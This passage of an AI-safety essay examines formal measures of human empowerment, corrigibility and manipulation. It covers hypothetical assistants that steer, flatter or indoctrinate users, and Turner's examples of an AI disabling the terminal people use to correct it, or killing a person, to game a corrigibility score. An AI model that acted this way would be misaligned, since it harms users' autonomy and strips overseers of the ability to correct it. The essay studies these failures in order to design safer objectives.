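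Elsa also starts out with no taste for jazz. She joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it, and she comes to love it too. She may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but after that the cult exploited her psychological weaknesses.

Finley has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a site shows each user, starts showing Finley a stream of videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on jazz. Finley never set out to learn to appreciate it. Commercial incentives probably shaped the recommendations more than any concern for broadening Finley's horizons, and platforms like this can make people watch compulsively. But nobody subjected Finley to anything like Elsa's treatment. Ammann considers the case neither clearly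 legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Daniel, Elsa and Finley now all love the same new thing. If they can also still reach the same goals, goal-based power gives them the same score, and so would a test based only on whether they approved of their taste. Ammann's proposal at least puts Daniel and Elsa at opposite ends, with Finley somewhere between.

She admits that self-determination doesn't settle everything and presents her proposal as a starting point. She wants to test it on parenting and education, which are hard cases because adults shape children's values all the time and small children direct very little of the process.

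Another objection, from a commenter, was that some changes might be good by a person's own standards, both now and after idealised reflection, even though she couldn't stop halfway. He compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann took this seriously, but she doubted that idealised reflection would lead each person to a single answer, or that anyone could know the answer in advance. She accepted that her criterion would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let people back out. She still thought that giving up the criterion risked much worse outcomes.

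The ability to change course seems the more useful half of her proposal, because people can stop and reconsider a value however it began. Hardly anyone directs how they come to care about honesty or the songs of their childhood, so a measure that required direction from the start would cast suspicion on most of what people value. But the ability to reconsider has to mean more than being free to leave. Finley could close the site at any moment, and nothing in Ammann's description rules out that Elsa could have walked out of the cult. Both may still have become less likely to ask whether they wanted to leave.

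### Having the capacity, using it, and having values of one's own

Having a capacity for self-governance is different from using it. *"The angel of the house" in the realm of ART*, a paper on egg and embryo donation for research, quotes Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp making this point about medical consent. A patient who is able to decide for herself may still agree to something she doesn't understand. Using the capacity is also different from ending up with values of one's own, here meaning values one would stand by after thinking about them and how one got them. A person can lack any one of these three and still have the other two.

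Nadia repays her debts promptly because her parents did, and she has never thought about why. She could, and if she did she would approve of the habit. She has the capacity to govern this value but hasn't used it, and nothing seems to be wrong. Frankfurt allows for such people when he says that some who want to be kind are naturally moved by kindness, without forethought or struggle.

But suppose Nadia has examined her standard of thinness, rejected it, and spent six months working on it with a therapist. It is getting weaker, but today it still put her off the pasta. She has the capacity to govern her values and is using it, though for now she still has a value that isn't her own. Ratoff's traveller would be in a similar position after waking up, noticing the strange new desire and starting to get rid of it.

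Losing only the capacity takes longer. Suppose Nadia settled her views about animals after years of careful thought, then left every awkward decision to an assistant for a decade. Her views are still her own and came from her own thinking, but she would no longer know how to start rethinking them. She must have done the original thinking earlier, since nobody can exercise a capacity they have lost. Prunkl lists a loss of competence to make decisions among the risks of handing more and more tasks to AI.

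Frankfurt describes a related case without the time lag. His willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would do whatever he could to restore the craving if it faded. He has considered his desire for the drug and made it his own, so Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely. But Frankfurt also says the addict's will isn't free, because the craving would move him just the same if he came to hate it.

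A person can also have the capacity in general but lack it in one area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous people but may be unable to control this one habit. An overall score for Nadia could therefore stay high while an assistant took away her ability to reconsider one subject, such as the assistant itself.

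Of the three, the capacity is the best one for an assistant's objective to measure. An assistant rewarded when Nadia held values she approved of would have a reason to give her values she would readily approve of. If it were rewarded for how often she reflected, it would have a reason to pester her to reflect. Measuring the capacity avoids both problems and keeps to the original idea of empowerment, which concerns what an agent could do.

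But Vice's objection still applies, because an ability doesn't protect a person if nothing would ever prompt her to use it. So the measure should count only the reflection she would carry out if she came across a good reason for it. Nadia passes on the subject of debts because, although she has never questioned her habit of repaying them, she would stop and think if a friend showed her that a lender was a swindler. If an old friend brought Elsa equally good evidence about the cult, she might well recite the answer it had taught her.

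## How could this capacity be written into a formula?

The 2005 definition of empowerment needs only a few changes to cover a person's values. Klyubin and his co-authors defined it using a channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. The most direct candidate for the missing part of the score is a channel from a person's reflection to her later values. This version is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it fails in two simple cases. Those failures are useful because the published measures closest to it have much the same problem.

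### A channel from reflection to values

An ordinary empowerment calculation describes the world by such things as where Nadia is and which buses are running. The extended description also lists what she values and what she believes. Let $R$ be the courses of reflection open to her on some question, and $V$ the value she holds afterwards. Her score on that question, $K$, is the capacity of the channel from one to the other:

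$$K = \max_{p(r)} I(R;\,V) = \max_{p(r)} \left[ H(V) - H(V \mid R) \right]$$

Here $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about where she will end up before anyone knows how she will reflect, and $H(V \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they know. The maximum is over how often she takes each course.

Take the standard of thinness that Nadia picked up at fourteen. She could go back over how she came by it and what it costs her, which supports giving it up. Or she could go over what it has done for her, which supports keeping it. Suppose she ends up with the value her reflection supports nine times in ten, and the tenth time habit or tiredness wins. The maximum comes when she takes the two courses equally often, so the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit:

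$$K = 1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

Her reflections work nine times in ten, but she scores only about half a bit because nobody can tell which tenth will go wrong.

A good teacher might help her notice when she is tired or only repeating what her classmates said. If that raises her success rate to 19 in 20, her score rises to 0.714 bits. If someone indoctrinates her so thoroughly that she keeps the standard however she reflects, $V$ no longer depends on $R$ and her score is 0. Unlike the ordinary measures, this score rises with teaching and falls with indoctrination, even though every dish on the canteen menu is still available to her.

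The formula has gaps even in these easy cases. $V$ records which value she holds but not whether she endorses it, although a designer could fix this by making each outcome a pair of the value and her verdict on it. A harder problem is that somebody has to list the possible outcomes in advance. When Nadia joined the poetry class, she couldn't have described the reader she was trying to become, and her assistant probably couldn't have either.

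The formula also doesn't distinguish success from its opposite. Suppose that going over the reasons for giving up the standard led Nadia to keep it nine times in ten, and going over the reasons for keeping it led her to give it up just as often. Her score would still be 0.531 bits, because mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, and the reasons she went over would predict the outcome just as well.

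Beliefs need a different channel, whose input should be the facts rather than Nadia's choice of how to reflect. If her choice were the input, the highest score would go to someone who could believe whatever she liked. If the canteen's beef is equally likely to come from a cruel farm or a decent one, and she ends up with the correct belief nine times in ten, the facts and her belief share 0.531 bits. The reversal problem is worse here, because an assistant that always convinced her of the opposite of the truth would give her the full 1 bit. A usable score for beliefs would have to measure how often she is right.

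### A switch for one's values

Suppose an engineer gives Nadia a device with two settings that reliably controls whether she judges meals by thinness. Her score is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two values. She now outscores the teacher's best pupil, even though she has stopped thinking about the question.

The switch would give her complete control over a value, so it may not be obvious what is wrong with it. *On the Necessity of Ideals* (Frankfurt, 2009) describes a culture long committed to widening people's options. The switch extends that commitment to the person's own mind. Frankfurt's later work is largely an argument that this extension fails, because some of what people care about has to be beyond their power to change at will.

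In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) says, "Our will is not invariably subject to our will." People can't start or stop loving something just by deciding to. Sometimes they can take steps that make love more or less likely, and sometimes nothing they do has any effect. He calls this constraint volitional necessity. It covers love in a broad sense, whether of a person, an ideal or a tradition, and also the things a person could never bring herself to do.

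The switch would take away what he calls caring. To care about something, a person has to want to go on wanting it, and be disposed to revive the desire if it starts to fade. Someone with an idle wish to flick a crumb off the table may be quite willing to act on it, but she wouldn't mind if the wish disappeared. A value that Nadia turned on and off with the device, and didn't mind losing, would be like that wish.

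Frankfurt also discusses David Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but he thinks anyone who had it would be irrational because of a defect in their will. Even someone who decided to spare the world after careful thought would have something wrong with him, since he had to think about it. The formula, however, gives people a higher score for being able to acquire monstrous values. Someone who could reliably come to hold any of eight values scores 3 bits. If one of the eight is a delight in cruelty, and Nadia could never bring herself to adopt it, she scores 2.81 bits.

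Nadia would also need some basis for deciding how to set the switch. Frankfurt argues that a person who suspends all her convictions can't begin to work out what to care about, because nothing would count as a reason for her. If Nadia had a switch for every value, she would gain one bit of empowerment for each but have no basis for choosing any setting.

The same formula gives fixed commitments too low a score. Nadia will go on loving her sister however she reflects on it, so she scores 0 bits on that question, the same as someone who has been indoctrinated. Frankfurt does distinguish love from addiction and compulsion, which may be just as hard to resist. People submit to a compulsion against their will, whereas someone who loves wholeheartedly can't help wanting to love, so the power that moves her is her own. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* he also says that some actions are wholly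 voluntary even though we have no real alternative to them.

This explains why a zero can be harmless, but it helps little with indoctrination. Elsa may be as wholehearted about jazz as Nadia is about her sister. Frankfurt holds that love can have any cause, and that whether an attitude is a person's own depends on how she stands towards it now, not on how she came to have it. By that test, Elsa's love of jazz may well be her own. Anyone who finds this hard to accept will need to add something to Frankfurt's account.

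*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes his claim that, unless people discover limits to what they can care about, their decisions would be arbitrary and their will too empty to be autonomous. It argues that people can form cares autonomously while still having the leeway to form others. But leeway guided by norms is very different from being able to change one's values by pressing a button, and both sides can agree that Nadia's values should depend on something better than an arbitrary press.

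Frankfurt thinks people can correct what they love by learning more about it or about themselves. They may find that it isn't what they took it for, or that it conflicts with something they love more. This suggests that a better input to the channel would be the facts a person could discover, and that changes nothing prompted shouldn't count. Nadia's love for her sister would then count as governed if a terrible enough discovery could weaken it, even though she can't will it away. Someone would still have to specify which discoveries ought to weaken it.

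### Steering her reflection

In another case, Nadia has no device, and her reflection again works nine times in ten. Her assistant chooses what she reads in the evenings. Whenever she begins to wonder about thinness, it shows her dieters' success stories, and 99 times in 100 she ends up reviewing the reasons for keeping the standard.

Her capacity is still 0.531 bits, because both courses of reflection remain open to her and each works as well as before. As with ordinary empowerment, how often she takes them doesn't affect her capacity.

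The obvious fix is to drop the maximum, as Myers and colleagues did for effective empowerment, and score the information her reflection actually carries about the outcome. She now keeps the standard 89.2% of the time, so the uncertainty about the outcome is only 0.494 bits before anyone knows how she reflected. Knowing how she reflected reduces this to 0.469 bits. The difference is about 0.025 bits, less than a twentieth of her capacity, so this score drops sharply when the assistant steers her.

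The score drops just as far for people whom nobody is steering. Nadia settled her views about animals after years of careful thought. When the subject comes up, she goes over the reasons against cruelty 99 times in 100, because she finds them convincing. With the same success rate, she also scores 0.025 bits. An assistant trying to raise her score would try to unsettle her views until she argued each side equally often, because that balance earns the highest score, however bad the case for one side is.

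The probabilities are identical, so no score that depends only on those probabilities can tell the two cases apart. The cases differ in why she keeps taking the same course. A better score would have to compare how she reflects with how she would have reflected if the assistant had behaved differently.

### How far people can correct an AI

The closest published relative of this formula is probably one that runs from a person to a machine. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, tries to measure how far an AI lets people correct it. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Turner's measure is the largest possible mutual information between the person's policy now and the AI's policy at some later time $n$:

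$$\max_{p(\pi^{\text{human}})} I\left(\pi^{\text{human}};\; \pi^{\text{AI}}_{n}\right)$$

He took the idea from empowerment, but his formula uses policies rather than actions. An AI that copied a person's movements, jumping left whenever she jumped left, would get no credit, because its underlying rule would never have changed. In his toy example, a person and an AI are deciding whether to paint a room red or blue, and the AI can disable the terminal she could use to reprogram it. An AI that disables the terminal immediately, or always forces one colour, gets the minimum score.

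Turner acknowledges the measure's faults, several of which match those of the reflection formula. An AI could score well by always doing the opposite of what people asked, or by killing the person just before carrying out her correction. The AI might also steer her into changing its policy only for situations that will never arise, although he thinks this problem goes away if she has enough ways of changing the policy. He calls the measure "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against", and offers it only to capture part of what people mean by correctability.

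He also suggests a test for telling manipulation from persuasion. If an AI presents true considerations, people who like red shoes buy red and people who like blue shoes buy blue. If everyone buys red regardless of their taste, the AI has manipulated them. The test works well in this example, but it assumes that the AI doesn't change people's tastes. If the AI first made everyone like red, they would all buy the red shoes they wanted, and the test would not detect a problem.

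One reader who commented on the essay imagined 10³⁰ good policies for the AI and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Complete control over which bad policy it follows counts as about 166 bits, but complete control over which good one counts as only about 100. The reader concluded that the measure needs some weighting by the changes people care about. The same applies to Nadia, who doesn't gain much from being able to choose among a thousand ways of being vain.

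The other idea concerns which options count as open to a person. Turner's maximum covers only policies that are "cognitively accessible" to her. Another commenter pointed out that this is hard to define, by imagining someone locked in a box with a computer that would give her full control over the AI if she typed the right password. Elsa has an option of this kind, since she would only have to hear her old friend out with an open mind. The reader who brought up the 10⁵⁰ bad policies suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale, so that an option counts for less the harder it is to find and carry out.

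Information theory already has a version of channel capacity that works like this, in which each input has a cost and the sender has a limited budget. It would improve the reflection formula. Suppose the cult makes doubt so hard on Elsa, through lost friends and sleepless nights, that she could take the doubting course at most once in a hundred times. With the same nine-in-ten reliability, her capacity within that limit falls from 0.531 to 0.025 bits. Nadia could easily reconsider her views about animals, so she keeps her 0.531 bits even though she hardly ever does. This separates one kind of steering from settled character without penalising anyone for having made up her mind. But it works only when the steering makes reconsidering harder. If the assistant simply made the alternative look dull, Nadia could reconsider as easily as before, so her capacity would not fall.

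### Goals about one's own values

Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power is another way to formalize this capacity. In their framework, a goal is any set of states. If the state includes Nadia's values, then no longer judging meals by thinness is a possible goal, just as getting to the pool is.

We can keep the four Sunday destinations, all certain, and add two goals about herself a year from now, one to have kept the standard of thinness and one to have dropped it. If she could achieve whichever one she chose with probability 0.9, the sum of squares would be 4 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 5.62, and her power would be 2.49 bits. Indoctrination makes one goal certain and the other impossible, which reduces the sum to 5 and her power to 2.32 bits. Manipulation now lowers her power, but only by 0.17 bits. If the AI also added a bus route to a fifth destination, her power would rise to 2.58 bits, so an AI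 that did both would score higher than one that left her alone.

The measured loss from indoctrination depends heavily on how the designer writes the list of goals. Suppose each goal combines an outing with a value, such as being at the pool on Sunday and having dropped the standard. There are eight combinations, each achievable nine times in ten, which gives Nadia 2.70 bits. Indoctrination leaves four combinations, all certain, which gives her 2 bits. Although nothing about her has changed, the loss is now 0.70 bits, about four times as much, and it would take three new bus routes to make up for it. This follows from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which makes power add up across parts of life that don't affect one another when goals combine in this way.

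Taken by themselves, the two goals about her own values also allow a direct comparison with the channel.

| Nadia's situation | Capacity of the channel (bits) | Information actually carried (bits) | Power over the two goals (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection works 9 times in 10 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.70 |
| A teacher raises this to 19 in 20 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.85 |
| Indoctrination fixes the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
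| Reflection backfires 9 times in 10 | 0.531 | 0.531 | −5.64 |
| She has the switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She is settled, and takes one course 99 times in 100 | 0.531 | 0.025 | 0.70 |
| The AI steers her into one course 99 times in 100 | 0.531 | 0.025 | 0.70 or −0.31 |

In all but the last two rows, the middle column assumes she takes both courses equally often. The goal-based score fixes the reversal problem because it counts whether she gets what she was aiming for. It also gives no reason to interfere with her when she is settled, but the switch still gets the highest score.

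Steering has two entries because it can work in two ways. If the AI sends Nadia down the same path even when she is trying to drop the standard, her chance of dropping it is only about 11%, and her power falls to −0.31 bits. If the AI instead makes her not want to drop it, her chance of dropping it if she did want to is unchanged, so she keeps her 0.70 bits. This is the Sunday cinema problem again, one level up. A designer could add goals about which values she wants to want, but the AI could then influence those too.

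Someone also has to decide which goals go on the list. Under the axiom that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, every goal on it counts the same, so the result depends on how finely the list divides them. If a list distinguished forty ways of being devoted to jazz and put every other interest under "hobbies", Elsa's conversion could look like liberation. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that specifying the set of goals opens the way to distortion "through misspecification and manipulation", since some goals come in many more variations than others.

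Their alternative is to make every possible state a goal, so nobody has to write a separate list of goals. But a designer still has to choose how much detail the states contain, which matters more for values than for bus stops because values have no obvious unit. They also suggest deriving the goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. That would avoid collecting data about Nadia, but would probably serve her worst where her values are unusual.

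Weighting the goals doesn't solve this problem. If Nadia sets the weights, the assistant can try to influence her choice. If she fixes them before it arrives, the score will be based on preferences she may no longer have. Giving equal weight to each goal on a list of broad goals that people have discussed in public seems the least bad option, since everyone could at least see what the list left out.

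Adding values also removes part of empowerment's appeal. Heitzig and Potham relied on structural facts, such as which actions lead to which states, because they thought a machine could infer those robustly. They say in a footnote that approaches based on values seem to need stronger assumptions about the AI's grasp of meaning. An assistant that doesn't understand Nadia can still count the buses, but it can't tell whether she has dropped a standard or just stopped mentioning it.

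Another of their suggestions, treating human power as a constraint, does help. The AI would pursue some other aim only in ways that don't let long-run power fall. A designer could apply this constraint to the score for self-governance separately from the score for everything else. The AI then couldn't make up for indoctrinating people by giving them more bus routes, and it would gain nothing by fitting people with switches or unsettling their convictions. They warn that such a constraint may sometimes be impossible to satisfy. It would also fail to catch anything the score misses, including the second kind of steering.

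### A penalty for lost options

An earlier proposal gave up neutrality altogether. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued that an AI that does what people intend can still harm them, because it can also reshape what they intend. They wanted AI systems to evaluate people's agency separately from the task. They defined agency as a sum over the goals available to a person, weighting each goal by how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it.

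A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another, so the formula multiplies the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. But this penalty has no effect when a goal is lost completely, which is the case it was meant to address. Suppose the pool and the cinema are each worth 1 to Nadia, and the AI makes the cinema worth 3 and the pool worth 0. The total still rises from 2 to 3, because multiplying the pool's value of 0 by the penalty factor gives 0. A simple fix would be to subtract a penalty proportional to each loss.

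Deciding who judges what contributes to her well-being is harder. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to make this judgment, since people can't foresee the effects of very complex actions. As a practical starting point, they propose checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would protect Nadia's freedom of thought in general terms, but it would give little guidance on the dieters' success stories.

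Their simulations have held up better than the formula. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that pay equally well in the long run. For example, one pays 1 every time, and another pays 100 one time in a hundred. Even an AI that only watched, and estimated each option's value from recent results, favoured some options over others, ranking the four first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time.

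Next they let the person's valuation of each option drift at random, to represent the ordinary influence of the world. After 10,000 choices the person was still using all four options about equally. Then they added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, and slightly raised the person's valuation of that option each time. This nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence. One option came to dominate, and the others almost disappeared. An AI that worked only from the person's original values did less damage, but the person's choices still narrowed.

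Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. If each random push has size 1 and may go either way, 10,000 of them mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 100. Ten thousand nudges of size 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. So a tiny influence can rival a large one if it never changes direction. The AI's influence was also self-reinforcing, because the AI kept backing whatever was already ahead.

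The simulated AI was truthful and had no aims of its own, which makes the result a useful warning about assistants that only try to please. But the simulation is a toy model that assumes people value something more when it is recommended to them, while real people sometimes get bored or do the opposite out of irritation. It also counts any narrowing of choice as a loss, even when someone's choices narrow because she has found her vocation.

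Mitelut and colleagues prevented the narrowing by setting a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of an option. They call the result trivial, and in the simulation it is, because they wrote the nudge themselves and knew its size. To enforce such a limit on Nadia's assistant, somebody would have to work out how much of a change in her values came from the assistant rather than from her.

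### How much of the change is hers?

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simple systems, had tried to measure something similar. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made what they called a tentative proposal for putting a number on autonomy. They begin by dividing the world into a system and its environment. The system is autonomous to the extent that its present state helps to predict its next state, over and above what the history of the environment already predicts:

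$$A = I(S_{n+1};\, S_n \mid E_n, E_{n-1}, \ldots)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ is the state of the environment. As a rough translation, suppose $S$ is which of two values Nadia holds, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. If next year she will hold whichever value the assistant has been telling her to, $A$ is 0. If she will hold whichever value she holds now, regardless of what anyone says, $A$ is 1 bit.

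This is almost the reverse of the reflection formula. A commitment that no reflection could change scored 0 there but gets the highest score here, which is fairer to Nadia's love for her sister. Bertschinger's 2009 research report for the Max Planck Society describes autonomy, measured this way, as closely related to memory. But staying the same isn't self-governance either, since a cult member whose convictions no outside evidence could change would score very high, whoever had instilled them.

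Using the measure also requires knowing who is influencing whom. Bertschinger and colleagues say that it works when the system can't affect its environment. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment and measuring how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant for arguments against eating meat, reads them, and becomes more convinced. Her environment now predicts her views very well, but only because she asked for those arguments. Subtracting everything it predicts would treat her own research as an outside influence.

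Nadia, like most people, is somewhere in between. She chooses some of what the assistant shows her, and the assistant chooses the rest partly by watching her. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) describes the first measure as crediting the environment with as much of the observed influence as possible and the system only with what remains. The two versions can therefore give very different answers about the same person. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) objects to the whole approach because correlations over time don't separate the system's contribution from the environment's.

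Bertschinger and colleagues have a version that resolves this ambiguity if researchers know the causal structure, meaning which parts act directly on which. Researchers might be able to learn that structure for Nadia's assistant, because its operators can log what it showed her and vary it deliberately, but the operators can't do the same with her thoughts.

But even complete knowledge of the causes leaves one kind of case open. Suppose Nadia keeps her view about the canteen's beef when the assistant has nothing new to report, and reverses it when the assistant shows her that she had the facts wrong. If both views are equally likely at the start, and so are both kinds of report, neither her old view nor the report alone predicts her new view, but together they determine it. Her autonomy is 1 bit by the first measure and 0 by the second. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic,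 and accept that nobody can attribute the outcome to the system or the environment alone. Any conversation in which one person gives another a good reason has this structure, but so does manipulation by an assistant that has studied its target and fits each message to what she already thinks.

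## Can help with thinking be told apart from manipulation?

A good reason and a well-aimed trick can be equally likely to change Nadia's mind, so a usable measure has to depend on something other than that likelihood. Suppose she asks her assistant to teach her moral philosophy over the winter. In October she thinks people should look after their own families and neighbours first. By March she thinks a stranger's suffering matters just as much as a neighbour's, and she is giving away a tenth of her pay.

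The assistant could have changed Nadia's values through lessons, by setting out the best arguments on each side, answering her questions and recommending books by people who disagree with one another. Or it could have run a campaign, saving its most harrowing stories about distant famines, all of them true, for the end of her double shifts and leaving out every reply. A good criterion would allow the lessons and forbid the campaign, even though Nadia has the same values in March either way.

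### Comparing her with a Nadia left alone

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. He was trying to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's openness to correction by the people it works for, and he scored manipulation like this:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max\left(0,\, -\text{empowerment}(\pi)\right)}{\text{sim}\left(P(V \mid \pi),\; P(V \mid \pi_0)\right)} - 1$$

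Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $V$ is the person's values. Empowerment is the power she gains from the AI's policy compared with doing nothing, so the top line rises above 1 only if the AI has cost her power. The bottom line measures how similar her likely values are under the two policies, from 1 if they are identical down to 0 if they don't overlap. One option Harms gives is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (Harms later withdrew his definition of power, because an AI could score well on it by ruining the world. The comparison of values doesn't depend on that definition.)

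Suppose Nadia had a 10% chance of reaching her new view by March on her own and a 60% chance with the lessons. Then $D$ is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.47. Even if the lessons don't reduce her power, they score 1.12 for manipulation, while leaving her alone scores 0. The campaign also scores 1.12 if it gives her the same 60% chance.

Harms used this comparison only because he had nothing better. He called it a bad choice because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they want on reflection, even by something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy".

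In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could tell him that a shop had closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him "intense stories about the suffering of pigs". By this rule the assistant can tell Nadia about the canteen's new supplier. But the rule still doesn't allow the philosophy lessons, because moral philosophy is largely about what to want for its own sake.

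Wei Dai, another researcher, pointed out a different problem. Suppose Nadia asks the assistant to block a diet company's advertisements. The advertisements would have changed her values if the assistant had done nothing, so blocking them moves her away from that baseline and counts as manipulation. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI also couldn't give people tools to protect themselves and, in the extreme, might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

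He replied by making the comparison over a very short interval. He imagined an AI with a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing in any given minute, and took as the baseline what a person would value if the AI had just frozen. The AI could then build her a fortress against propagandists if she asked for one, because her values during any one minute would hardly depend on whether the AI was acting in that minute.

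This probably answers Dai, but it barely penalizes slow manipulation. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of Nadia's new view from 10% to 60% in a thousand equal steps, and the assistant compares each step only with the moment before it. Halving a small shift cuts its divergence to about a quarter, so the thousand divergences add up to about 0.00065, compared with 0.75 if the whole winter's change is measured at once. The simulated assistant of Mitelut and colleagues, whose tiny nudges all went the same way, would have passed easily.

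In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) keep the long comparison but change the baseline to suit the setting. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. They limit how far a person's preferences may move from that baseline in one step, and they also limit the total movement to deal with slow drift. Nadia's lessons would then be fine, since a human tutor would probably have changed her about as much.

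Unfortunately, the campaign would also be allowed, for the same reason. Their formula also compares average preferences under the two policies, so an assistant could indoctrinate Nadia in one of two opposite directions, chosen by coin toss, without changing the average. Harms's version compares whole distributions, so it would detect this.

A reader had suggested a similar idea to Harms, that a request to learn philosophy should allow the AI an ordinary amount of influence and no more. Harms liked the idea but worried that the AI might use that influence to brainwash its user, for example if a propagandist offered resources to any AI that did so. All these comparisons measure how much Nadia has changed, so they cannot distinguish the lessons from the campaign, which changed her equally.

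### Comparing her with an ideal Nadia

A different baseline is what Nadia would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thought. On this view, the assistant manipulates her if it pushes her away from that conclusion and counsels her if it pushes her towards it. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has several worries. He questions whether reflection has a well-defined result, and refers readers to Joe Carlsmith's discussion of idealised values. He also wonders whether a person with literally infinite time would go mad, and what share of people would end up with true beliefs.

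The worry that reflection may not lead to a single result is serious, because the order in which someone considers arguments can affect what she concludes. Imagine a hundred copies of Nadia, each with unlimited time and a good library. Some begin with arguments for treating everyone's suffering alike, and others with arguments about loyalty. What each copy finds convincing in the first year affects which books she opens in the second and how she reads them. Perhaps all hundred converge. But if seventy end up impartial and thirty loyal, the assistant needs a rule for choosing between them, and reflection can't supply one because the copies might disagree about the rule too.

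One commenter on Byrnes's essay compared an advanced AI to a translator guiding a bus full of strangers on a short trip around Italy, and argued that even a translator who could read every passenger's mind would find no true itinerary. Others were more hopeful. One considered something like idealised reflection necessary for any good future. Another thought it could separate help from manipulation if it were well defined, but doubted that people's contradictory desires have a coherent ideal version.

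Even if the baseline is well defined, it can misclassify influence, because it depends only on the direction of the push, not the method. Suppose ideal Nadia treats strangers and neighbours alike. The campaign pushes her towards that ideal, so it is wrongly classed as counsel. An excellent lesson on the case for loyalty might push her away from it for a month or two, and would then be wrongly classed as manipulation.

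In practice, the assistant would also have to rely on its own guess about ideal Nadia, and if it were confident in that guess, it could justify overruling the actual Nadia. Byrnes asks whether this defines manipulation or sets a different goal, in which the AI works out people's deepest values and pursues them. The second seems more accurate.

### Teaching without caring what she concludes

The campaign was manipulative partly because the assistant was trying to produce a particular conclusion. So perhaps the rule should restrict the assistant's aims and let Nadia's values change.

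Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worked out how to train an AI in this way. They start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which is easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. An agent has an incentive to control something when its actions can affect its reward by way of that thing. To remove the incentive, the designers cut that path from the calculation. If $U$ is the reward, $a$ is the action under consideration and $Z$ is the delicate state, the agent maximises

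$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\right] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\, Z_{a})\right]$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the delicate state would have been under some default action $\bar a$. The agent acts in the real world but scores itself as if its action had left the delicate state on its default course.

In their simplest example, a robot is sent to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her in and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as though she were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing her and takes the long route. If she falls in by accident, it takes the short route, because it adapts to changes it had no reason to cause.

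Suppose an assistant is rewarded according to Nadia's ratings out of ten. She would give honest lessons a 7. She would give flattery a 5 at first, but after a winter of it she would give everything a 9. An ordinary assistant therefore flatters her. A path-specific assistant scores flattery at 5, the rating she would give if her standards hadn't changed, so it teaches her instead. Unlike Harms's formula, this method doesn't penalise the change in her values. If the lessons lead her to care about distant strangers, the assistant can start helping her choose charities.

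The default action brings back some of the problems with baselines, since somebody has to choose it and predict what would follow. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that experiments alone can't establish these effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted less with the path-specific objective than with an ordinary one, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random, so a system can influence preferences without aiming to.

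So the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People's convictions may often be like that. But Farquhar and colleagues also consider that the most interesting material for someone, given her current beliefs, might be the material that would radicalise her. An assistant whose only goal was to keep Nadia reading might find that famine stories held her attention best at midnight, and so run the whole campaign unintentionally.

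Byrnes raises a different objection, that an AI can't explain things well without also steering what people want. He thinks the most important job for advanced AI will be to discover true and surprising things and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying new examples until she understands. Byrnes wants AI to be something like a disagreeable nerd who badly wants people to understand. He argues that an AI that doesn't care what its listeners believe afterwards will be incomprehensible or useless, and that beliefs and desires are too closely connected for it to steer one without the other.

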